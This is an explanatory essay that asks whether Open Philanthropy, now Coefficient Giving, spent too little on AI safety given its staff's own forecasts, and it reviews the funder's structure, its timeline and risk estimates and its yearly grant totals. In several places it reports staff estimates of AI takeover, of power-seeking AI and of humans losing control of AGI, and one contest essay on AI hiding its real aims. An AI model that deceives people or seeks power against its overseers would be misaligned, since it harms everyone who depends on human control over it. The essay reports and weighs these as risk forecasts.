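# Did Open Philanthropy Spend Too Little on AI Safety by Its Own Risk Estimates?

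## The funder, its money and the charge against it

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches causes and recommends grants to wealthy donors. Most of the money comes from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The grants fund work including malaria prevention, campaigns against cages for hens, housing reform and AI safety, which here means research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested in the subject, and became one of the field's largest philanthropic funders.

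From 2022 on, critics argued that Open Philanthropy was still spending far too little on AI safety. They compared its yearly grants with forecasts its own staff had published, and said that people who believed those forecasts should have been giving much more. Whether that criticism is fair depends a good deal on whose money it is and on what can stop a grant.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and Good Ventures

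Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and left it to start Asana, a project-management software company. Tuna was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. In 2010 the couple signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth, and in 2011 they founded Good Ventures, the foundation that holds much of their philanthropic money. The Washington Post's 2014 profile *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz had made $8.1 billion. By November 2025 the fortune stood at $20 billion, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), and the couple had put another $10 billion into the foundation.

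Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away well over the half of their wealth that the pledge asks for. In *Our Story*, they promise to keep going "until we've moved the last dollar out the door", and Coefficient Giving (2025) describes them as committed to spending down the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Tuna was 25 when she signed the pledge, so their giving could continue for decades. The couple still intended to give away any money that Open Philanthropy did not spend on AI in 2022. Critics worried that if very powerful AI came soon, money saved for 2045 might arrive too late to affect how it went.

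Good Ventures reported having no full-time employees and relying on two outside organisations, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it began in 2011 as a collaboration named GiveWell Labs, was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became fully independent in 2017. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of that time the organisation worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The change of name to Coefficient Giving accompanied an effort to serve other donors too. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million of the more than $1 billion directed in 2025. In the years the critics were discussing, though, the money came overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

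### Who decides

Coefficient Giving investigates grants, but other organisations generally pay for them. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. A staff member finds a possible grantee and sounds out senior colleagues, then spends one to three months investigating (four to six for complicated grants). Managers and senior leadership review a written case and either conditionally approve the grant or reject it. If they approve it, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to an organisation that holds money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which runs legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded, and most of the exceptions fell through at the grantee's request.

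The staff largely decide single grants, with the couple's approval close to a formality, but they have much less control over the size of the budgets. Alexander Berger, who became sole chief executive in 2023, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that Open Philanthropy recommends grants, is not a foundation, and does not ultimately control what happens to the couple's personal resources. He added that both had lately become more involved, so some decisions the staff would recently have made alone would now reflect their input. Tuna also chairs the organisation's boards and Moskovitz sits on them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The 99.5% figure is weak evidence of what would have happened had the staff asked for an AI budget ten times as large, because it counts only proposals that the organisation's own leadership had already approved, within budgets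 the couple had accepted.

The claim that Open Philanthropy spent too little can be a criticism of the advisers, who might have asked for more money, or of the donors, who might have refused to give it.

### Two portfolios, and why the money is divided

For most of the period, Open Philanthropy divided its programmes into two portfolios. The global health and wellbeing portfolio covered global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and economic policy. The global catastrophic risks portfolio, which the organisation called "longtermist" until 2023, covered AI, biosecurity and efforts to build both fields, such as training and fellowships. The amount granted for AI therefore depended on how much money the catastrophic risks portfolio got and how much of that went to AI.

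The organisation keeps separate pots of money because of a policy it named worldview diversification. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and for years its head, first set out the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), where he used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. His clearest example concerned chickens. By the estimates he used, a leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns aimed at food companies could give a hen the equivalent of one good year for about one cent. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's will conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters will conclude that they do none. Almost no view in between makes the two equally good, so a funder that compares everything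 on a single scale will give nearly all of its money to one or the other, based on a moral guess.

Open Philanthropy chose to allocate substantial money to each worldview it found plausible, partly because of diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like AI risk and animal welfare, at the margin he had in mind, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a fixed sum does five units of good in the best and one unit in each of the others. Ten such sums spread evenly do 5 + 9 = 14 units, while all ten spent on the best do 2 × 5 = 10. On the same assumptions, the two strategies tie when the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, and beyond that concentrating the money does more good. Karnofsky acknowledged that a worldview whose opportunities were orders of magnitude better would probably outweigh the problem of diminishing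 returns. People who think AI may well end human civilisation tend to believe that reducing that risk offers opportunities of this kind.

The other part of the case is a philosophical claim that arithmetic cannot refute. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* holds that some moral outlooks share no common scale, so no neutral calculation could show that one beats another by any factor. It acknowledges that this position is controversial and accepts that the organisation will therefore fail to maximise its impact by any single standard.

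Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes each bucket of money as if it were a different person, with different values, who spends their share as they think best. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that the buckets focused on the long-term future together receive at least half of all available capital, the largest share. The same post left the final decision on the split to the funders of Good Ventures.

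### The budget cap and the funding bar

A funder that divides its money this way can turn down a grant for two different reasons, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

A budget cap limits what one portfolio may spend, however good its remaining opportunities are. A funding bar is the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which the organisation will still make a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives a numerical bar for global health. Its unit is the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 units. Each grant must be expected to produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or about one healthy year for every $50. Risky grants can also meet the bar, because a 10% chance of 30,000 units per dollar counts the same as a certain 3,000.

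The staff rarely calculate a figure of this kind for AI grants. Nobody can measure how much a research project has lowered the chance of a catastrophe, so for goals like that they rely more on intermediate aims, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. They still apply a bar, but it is a matter of judgement, and an outsider cannot easily check where it is.

Suppose a portfolio has $100 million for the year, and a grant must be expected to do at least 10 points of good per dollar to be funded.

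- **The budget cap stops the grant.** By October the staff have committed the whole $100 million to grants that score 15 or more. A university group then asks for $2 million for a project that scores 12. The project clears the bar comfortably and the staff would like to fund it, but the money has run out. If the donors add $2 million, the project goes ahead.
- **The funding bar stops the grant.** The staff have searched all year and found only $70 million worth of grants that score 10 or more. The group asks for $2 million for a project that scores 6. There is $30 million sitting unspent, and the staff still say no, because they expect that $2 million to do more good later or somewhere else. Extra money from the donors would change nothing. A better project would, and so would a lower bar.

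Real cases are less clear, because a funder's bar depends on how much money it has. A funder that keeps running out in October will sensibly raise its bar until the budget lasts the year. It then tells rejected applicants that their projects fell short of the bar, when the underlying cause is a shortage of money. Something like this happened in global health. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz held so much stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Partly in response, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its bar for global health grants.

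The budget cap and the funding bar can also change separately. In early 2024 Berger announced a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if the staff could find enough grants above the bar, which they had raised after 2022 and did not intend to lower.

Worldview diversification deliberately restricts moving money to whichever area has the best unfunded grants. If all the money sat in one pool, a cap on a single cause would make little sense. Even in March 2026, when nearly every programme's budget was growing, Coefficient Giving acknowledged in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some zero-sum choices between worldviews remained.

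### The charge

The critics' case comes down to three steps:

1. Open Philanthropy's staff forecast that very powerful and dangerous AI might come soon. As early as 2016 the organisation put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years, as Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall, and some of its staff later published nearer dates.
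2. The AI grants were small. In 2024, nine years after the first of them, Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research.
3. Given the forecasts, larger grants were called for.

Anyone can check the first two steps against published forecasts and grant records. The third is an inference. To get from a 10% chance of disaster to a particular budget, one also has to know what the next dollar would buy, and whether it would buy more now than in five years.

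This is a charge of inconsistency, so it is harder to dismiss than a complaint that a funder has the wrong priorities. Open Philanthropy could not answer it by saying that AI forecasts are unreliable unless it also disowned the forecasts its own people had published. It could, however, answer that an organisation does not have beliefs in quite the way a person does. Berger wrote in 2024 that his staff disagreed profoundly about how likely the catastrophes were, and he has since said that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. The couple whose money it was may have held other views again. Some of the gap between forecasts and grants could come from disagreement between the people who made the forecasts and the people who set the budgets.

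Open Philanthropy has conceded part of the charge. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) judged in retrospect that technical spending in 2024 had been too slow. He left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, and he did not say that the whole AI budget had been too small for the risks his staff described.

There are three competing explanations for the gap. The first is that the donors' money was limited and divided among worldviews, and Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on catastrophic risks in late 2022, so good AI grants went unfunded for lack of money. The second is that the money was available, but too few people were working to find, investigate and approve good grants. The third is that few of the further grants on offer were good enough, and it was right to save the money for better ones, even for someone who believed the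 forecasts.

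## What Open Philanthropy's staff said about AI timelines and risk

Open Philanthropy's staff published estimates of the chance that transformative AI, or AGI, arrives by a given date (timelines) and the chance that it ends in disaster (risk estimates). Critics need both to argue that Open Philanthropy spent too little, because AI could arrive early without causing a disaster, and a disaster expected in 2090 is a weak reason to hurry grants out in 2022.

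### When the staff expected transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) called the oldest forecast, at least 10% within 20 years, moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. The best survey of AI researchers he could find gave similar odds, but he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and warned that they were not a representative sample. He wrote that without the forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so high.

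Open Philanthropy then spent several years on more careful estimates. For a 2020 report, *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, staff researcher Ajeya Cotra used the human brain's computing power to estimate how large an AI model would have to be to do the hardest human work. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train one, based on how training computation usually grows with model size. Finally, she projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how much more companies or governments would be willing to spend. In her model, transformative AI becomes likely once somebody can afford the training run. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the result was close to what she believed all things considered, though on a different day she might have given a meaningfully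 different number.

Her colleague Tom Davidson got much later dates in 2021 from a forecast that deliberately considered only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), used Davidson's estimate as a sceptical starting point and ended up with higher odds. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier and put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at about 15%.

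All of these forecasts include a figure for 2036, the end of Karnofsky's original 20 years.

| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Year of even odds | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | at least 10% | not given | not given |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 15% | about 2050 | about 80% |
| Davidson, 2021 (AGI) | 8% | after 2100 | 20% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | over 10% | about 2060 | about two-thirds |
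| Cotra, 2022 | about 35% | about 2040 | not given |

The 80% figure for Cotra's report comes from Karnofsky's summary in *AI Timelines* (2021), which gives 2055 instead of 2050 as the year the probability reaches 50%.

Some rows describe slightly different events. In 2016 Karnofsky defined the event only by how much AI changed the world. By 2021 he meant systems that could automate essentially all the work of scientific and technological progress. Cotra's 2020 forecast was for an AI able to do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough, since the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. This lower bar explains part of her ten-year shift.

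Her 2020 model also had a large error. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, Cotra predicted companies' spending and the price of computation well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year cuts the computation needed for the same result by a factor of about 4, and improving by 200% a year cuts it by about 240. With the right rate, her dates would have been considerably earlier. But anyone arguing that Open Philanthropy failed to act on its estimates in 2020 has to use the median Cotra gave then, not the one she would have given with better data.

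### How likely they thought a catastrophe was

In his 2021 post, Karnofsky estimated that if transformative AI arrived this century, there was at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. That figure includes both a world run by digital people (minds that run on computers) and a world run by AI with the wrong goals. It is not a risk estimate, because he did not say how much of the 50% would be bad.

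Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated the risk directly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He listed six steps that would lead to an existential catastrophe, the first being that it becomes feasible by 2070 to build AI systems able to plan and seek power. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six together to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He gave the first step a probability of 65%, so his estimate implies a risk of about 8% if such systems are feasible by then. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

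Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thinks the method is deeply flawed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he calls it a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", arguing that anyone who splits a story into enough stages and adds a little doubt at each one can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

Some of Carlsmith's colleagues were far more worried than he was. Four Open Philanthropy staff answered a 2021 survey on how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do, or did not optimise for, what the people deploying them intended. They gave 0.5, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.06. The question had no deadline and did not assume that AGI would arrive by any particular date, so even someone who agreed with Carlsmith should have given a somewhat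 higher number than his. That is unlikely to explain the gap between his 5% and the 50% that two of them gave. Four people are too few to represent the whole staff, but their answers show that some people at Open Philanthropy already put the chance of disaster at 50% before the critics took up the subject.

Cotra argued in 2022 that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead by the most straightforward route and took no specific countermeasures. Late that year Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to put the odds of takeover under 10% or over 90%. A reply to Yudkowsky's post quotes the passage.

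Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handled grants for AI governance and policy, gave two views of the risk from AI in 2025. Going by his own reasoning, he had thought since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone would die or be severely disempowered. When he also considered other approaches to the question and the views of people who disagreed with him, he was more agnostic, and had not consistently thought this outcome probable. A grantmaker could reasonably act on either view, though critics usually want a single number from each person.

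### The 2023 contest panel

The broadest set of staff estimates comes from an essay contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that influenced the organisation's views on either of two questions:

1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

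They used "AGI" to mean roughly an AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. A panel of anonymous employees judged the essays. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that the panelists' own answers ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second.

Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.5%, and multiplying the two high ends gives 22.5%. These figures are not necessarily the organisation's range for the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there may be nobody on the panel who held both high numbers. The person who put AGI at 45% may have put catastrophe at 5%, which gives 2.25%. The first question also stops at 2043, while the second assumes AGI by 2070 and sets no deadline for the catastrophe. This difference matters because AGI that arrived in 2035 might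 well be more dangerous than AGI that arrived in 2065, since there would be less time to prepare for it.

The low figure is better supported than the high one. A panellist's total risk from AGI built by 2070 is their chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by their chance of catastrophe if that happens. Everyone on the panel gave at least about a 10% chance of AGI by 2043, and the chance by 2070 cannot be lower. Everyone also gave at least about a 5% chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070, so everyone's estimates implied a total risk of at least about 0.5%.

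A panellist's estimate of the total risk could have been higher than 22.5%. Someone who gave a 45% chance of AGI by 2043, an 80% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 50% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 would put the total risk at 40%. The second question covered only loss of control, so a panellist who also feared that people would deliberately use AGI to do great harm would have had to add something for that.

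The prizes caused more dispute than the panel's numbers did. Schukraft and his fellow judges chose the winners from 135 submissions, and the winning essays leaned heavily towards scepticism (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another that the chance of AI hiding its real aims was below 1% by default. The organisation separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which highly accurate general forecasters had expected slower AI progress and less danger than Open Philanthropy's staff did.

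Some readers concluded that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried at the worst possible time. One commenter replied to Yudkowsky's post that all the prize money had gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, while events pointed to shorter timelines and higher risk. Schukraft had already answered a milder version of this complaint in 2023. He said the judges wanted the best challenges to their own views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than they were. He added that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views very much.

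His answer is only partly convincing. The rules rewarded essays that changed a judge's mind in either direction, and a strong argument for 80% by 2043 would also have challenged a panel whose highest estimate was 45%. But if the judges barely changed their estimates, the prizes are no evidence that they had lowered them, and the March figures still described their views fairly well in September.

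### Whose estimates were they?

In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a list of its staff's main writings on AI and warned readers not to take them as an institutional view. It said that "no such view exists" because program staff often disagreed. The staff estimates above support this, since they range from 5% to 50%, and they leave no single figure against which to judge the organisation's spending.

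Open Philanthropy had earlier been less careful to separate its staff's views from its own. On its website, it used "our view" and "we think" when discussing the 2016 forecast. Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive at the time, wrote that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the longer reports "to inform our longtermist grantmaking". A funder that pays for forecasts to guide its grants can't reasonably treat them later as only its employees' personal views.

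It is harder to establish whether the forecasts guided the grants. Yudkowsky believes they did, and he thinks the published estimates greatly understated the danger, so his complaint is nearly the reverse of the usual one. He recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view, and that applicants should expect it to judge them on roughly those premises.

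The people who replied to him gave different, or at least fuller, accounts. One, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be about right. But this person thought these beliefs made little difference to technical grants, because people nearly always prefer to work on scenarios where AI comes soon and is dangerous, which are easier to influence. According to another reply, many staff believed in shorter timelines and higher risk than that, and most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at such scenarios. Several of these people had ties to Open Philanthropy, and they were describing events from about five years earlier, mostly without supporting documents.

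If their account is right, Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy is wrong, but the charge of underspending becomes somewhat more serious. Grantmakers who privately expected AI sooner and thought it more dangerous than the published reports suggested had more reason to spend than those reports imply.

The contest panel is better evidence of views across the organisation than anyone's memory. It included staff from both the global health and wellbeing side and the catastrophic risks side, and nobody on it put the chance of AGI by 2043 below about 10%. The panel was not a random sample, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many people were on it, but the figures are hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few AI enthusiasts.

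Berger had longer timelines than many of his colleagues. In March 2026 he wrote in Coefficient Giving's annual letter that people with short AGI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had started each of the last few years on some level expecting AI progress to slow down, and it had not. This slightly weakens the charge of inconsistency, because a chief executive who half expects a slowdown and approves modest budgets is acting on his beliefs. He also reported that Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who wrote the organisation's best-known forecasting reports, had all left during 2025.

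By September 2026 the official tone was quite different. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work wrote that "transformative AI may arrive soon". He or she reported shorter personal timelines than before and gave these shorter timelines as one reason for a steep rise in grants. The post gives no probability that could be used to calculate a budget, and it doesn't show what anyone believed in 2020.

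A critic can fairly use different estimates for different years. For 2016 to 2020, the fair estimate is at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which Open Philanthropy published as its own view and used to set priorities. That estimate didn't include a probability of catastrophe. For 2021 and 2022, a critic can fairly judge the catastrophic risks portfolio against Karnofsky's forecast, with Carlsmith's 5%, and later his 10% or more, as a rough guide to the danger. Cotra's median of 2040 was her own and dates only from August 2022. From 2023, a critic can fairly judge the whole organisation against the low ends of the panel's ranges, which were 10% for AGI by 2043 and 5% for catastrophe if AGI comes by 2070. The answers near 50% were the views of individuals, so a critic can use them to show that particular grantmakers had reason to push for more spending, but not to show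 what Open Philanthropy as a whole believed.

None of these numbers came from Moskovitz or Tuna, so they are evidence about what the staff should have asked the couple for, not about what the couple should have agreed to.

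## What was spent on AI safety each year

The yearly totals quoted for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants come from several sources, which counted different things. For the years up to 2023, outsiders added up grants in the organisation's public database. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, did this for 2015 to 2021, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2024, did it for 2023. The totals from 2024 onwards are official. Berger and Coefficient Giving gave figures for technical research in the annual letters of March 2025 and March 2026, and Coefficient Giving gave figures for a wider group of AI programmes in September 2026.

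All the AI figures below are best read as commitments. Commitments for a year include the full value of every grant approved that year, while payments include only the money sent out that year. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. That adds $11 million to commitments for 2021 and, if the instalments are equal, about $2.2 million to payments in each of the five years.

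Grilo's main results are a trend and a projection, so the single-year figures up to 2022 come from another, unofficial tally of the database.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | about $31 million a year on average, in 2020 dollars | Technical research and policy | Calculated from Grilo |
| 2015 | $1 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
| 2016 | $7 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
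| 2017 | $43 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
| 2018 | $4 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
| 2019 | $64 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
| 2020 | $20 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
| 2021 | $91 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
| 2022 | $119 million | AI grants in the database | Unofficial tally |
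| 2023 | $46 million | AI safety grants in the database | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2024 | $28 million | Technical grants posted by October | Unofficial count |
| 2024 | $46 million, at first "roughly $50 million" | Technical research, whole year | Coefficient Giving; Berger |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical research, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
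| 2025 | $157 million | Technical research | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical research, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | Technical research, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are both $46 million by coincidence. The 2023 figure is an outsider's total for AI safety grants in general, while the 2024 figure is the official total for technical research alone. Because they cover different things, they don't show that spending was flat.

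### 2015 to 2021

Grilo used the 107 grants that Open Philanthropy's website listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", because the downloadable version of the database had only three grants under that heading. In Berger's review of 2024, the same heading covered technical research and policy, while field-building came under a separate capacity-building programme.

Grilo converted the grants to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the seven yearly totals, with a slope of about $9 million a year. When he extended the line and allowed for inflation, it reached $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. The community forecast for 2025 on the website Metaculus was about $70 million at the time.

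The line fit the data weakly, explaining only about 42% of the variation between years. If there had been no underlying trend, chance would have produced a slope at least this far from zero about 11% of the time. Grilo turned that 11% into roughly 90% confidence that yearly giving had grown, but the 11% is a p-value, which doesn't measure the probability that a trend is real. His standard error implies a 90% interval for the slope that runs from slightly below zero to about $19 million a year. With seven data points, a much more precise estimate would have been surprising.

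His projection provides a check on the unofficial tally. The $105 million he projected for 2025 is about $96 million in 2020 dollars. A fitted line of this kind passes through the average of the data, here at the middle year, 2018, so subtracting seven years of growth gives an average of about $31 million a year. The unofficial tally averages about $33 million before adjusting for inflation. The two counts probably differ over a few grants, but they cover much the same spending.

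A single year's total is also a poor measure of Open Philanthropy's interest in AI. The total was $43 million in 2017, including $30 million from Good Ventures to OpenAI's nonprofit, and $4 million in 2018. Grilo tested the grant sizes and found that they fitted a lognormal distribution, in which most grants are fairly small and a few are very large. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports the same pattern, with a median AI safety grant of about $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million.

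### 2022 and 2023

The tally's $119 million for 2022 was a record at the time and already exceeded Grilo's projection for 2025. It is consistent with the organisation's own account of the year, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, in which Berger reported a significant expansion of longtermist grantmaking, with open calls that turned up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects.

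The total then fell by about 60% in 2023, after the donors' assets had shrunk the previous year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the 2023 total at $46 million. The unofficial tally has only $31 million, probably because its compiler finished before Open Philanthropy had posted all of that year's grants. Even at $46 million, Open Philanthropy was probably the world's largest funder of AI safety. The second largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million.

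These figures are usable but not as good as the later official ones. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* defines AI safety as research to reduce risks from advanced AI, yet its examples for 2023 include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, and $245,000 for a training programme. Someone else could count different grants and get a different total. Payments in 2023 probably fell by less than commitments did, because grantees were still receiving instalments from earlier multi-year grants.

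Spending on AI safety averaged about $85 million a year from 2021 to 2023, nearly twice the 2023 figure, so a critic's case depends heavily on which year is used.

### The several totals for 2024

In October 2024 an outsider spent a few hours going through the grants database and counted $28 million for technical AI safety that year. They separated policy grants from the rest, then sorted the rest by research area, usually from their titles alone. They acknowledged that there were certainly errors.

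About 68% of the $28 million went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The rest went to interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and a few other approaches. Excluding evaluations, technical funding had fallen about 80% from its 2022 peak. The author concluded that very few grants went directly to making AI systems safe, and worried that better tests would help people see dangerous systems coming but do nothing to stop them.

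A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that $28 million was a modest underestimate. Two months of the year remained, and some approved grants were not yet on the website, so the figure wasn't directly comparable with those for 2022 and 2023. Many of the year's grants had also come from a single call for proposals on evaluations. The staff member disagreed about the value of evaluations too, arguing that people may put more effort into safeguards if they can see what a model can do and how fast that is changing. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of technical training and field-building from its capacity-building budget, which the count largely missed.

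In March 2025, Berger put technical AI safety commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million. Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter put them at $46 million. The letter doesn't explain the change, but the earlier number was round and the difference is too small to matter. The October count had included only about 60% of the year's technical grants, so it missed more than "modest" suggests.

This also weakens the finding of an 80% fall. In the October count, technical work other than evaluations got about $9 million in 2024, so an 80% fall implies about $45 million in 2022. Berger reported that the technical team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on benchmarks for AI agents. If that was all the evaluation money, other technical work got between $21 million and $25 million over the full year, and its funding fell by about half from 2022. If evaluations kept their 68% share to the end of the year, other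 work got about $15 million, and its funding fell by about two-thirds. So the outsider was right that this research had lost a lot of funding, but probably overstated how much.

The largest total for 2024, $168 million, has a different scope. Coefficient Giving described it as commitments across "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". If that description is exact, subtracting the $46 million for technical research leaves $122 million for field-building and security, which includes work like stopping thieves from copying a company's AI models. Field-building probably took most of that, because Berger wrote in early 2025 that no one at the organisation had been clearly responsible for security work in recent years.

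It is unclear whether the $168 million includes policy grants. Coefficient Giving did not list policy, which suggests that it left policy out. But in the same statement it cited a grant to Epoch AI as an example of how its AI work was expanding, and Berger had placed Epoch under governance and policy in his review of 2024. Coefficient Giving may therefore have counted some of the governance and policy team's grants as field-building. Either way, $168 million is a minimum for all its AI work in 2024, because any policy grants left out would add to the total.

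Comparisons with earlier years are difficult for the same reason. Grilo's figures include policy and mostly exclude capacity building, while Coefficient Giving's wider total includes field-building and may exclude policy. Only technical research is clearly in both. Some of the apparent increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 therefore comes from the change in what was counted. By Berger's account, technical spending was too slow in 2024.

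Open Philanthropy spent $50 million on AI safety in 2024 if the term means only technical research. The broader total is $168 million, more than two-thirds of which went to other work. The choice between these totals changes the size of the underspending complaint by a factor of three or more.

### 2025 and 2026

Technical grants rose to $157 million in 2025, 3.4 times the 2024 amount, and were spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter. The wider total, which includes other work, roughly doubled to $351 million, and technical research rose from about 27% of it to about 45%. Technical grants alone were about 50% more than the $105 million that Grilo had projected for technical and policy work together.

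In the same letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to the wider group of AI programmes in 2026. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures don't include biosecurity, where grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

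The distinction between commitments and payments matters more in 2026 than in any earlier year because the grants have become so large. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. A good part of the billion dollars for 2026 will therefore pay for work in 2027 and 2028, so researchers' funding will not triple in a single year.

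The billion is also a forecast. It comes from a statement in early autumn in which Coefficient Giving gave no separate figure for technical research in 2026.

### What is missing from the public database

Every outside count relies on the grants database, which mostly records Good Ventures' money. Berger said in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy generally left out grants it had advised other donors to make, partly to avoid taking undue credit for them. He said the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work and might be retired. In 2024 other donors supplied about 15% of the money across all causes, so the omission was noticeable but not huge.

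The database's omissions may be more serious for AI policy. Coefficient Giving has told prospective donors that it sometimes finds outstanding grants that Good Ventures chooses not to make, such as grants to some conservative groups that could do influential work on AI policy. If another donor funds such a group on Coefficient Giving's advice, the grant will generally not be in the database.

Staff also post grants some time after approving them, as the October count showed, and some AI safety grants apparently stay private. Nearly all of these gaps make an outside count too low. Someone who adds up the database in December and compares the result with an official total from an earlier year will tend to find a drop in spending even if there was none.

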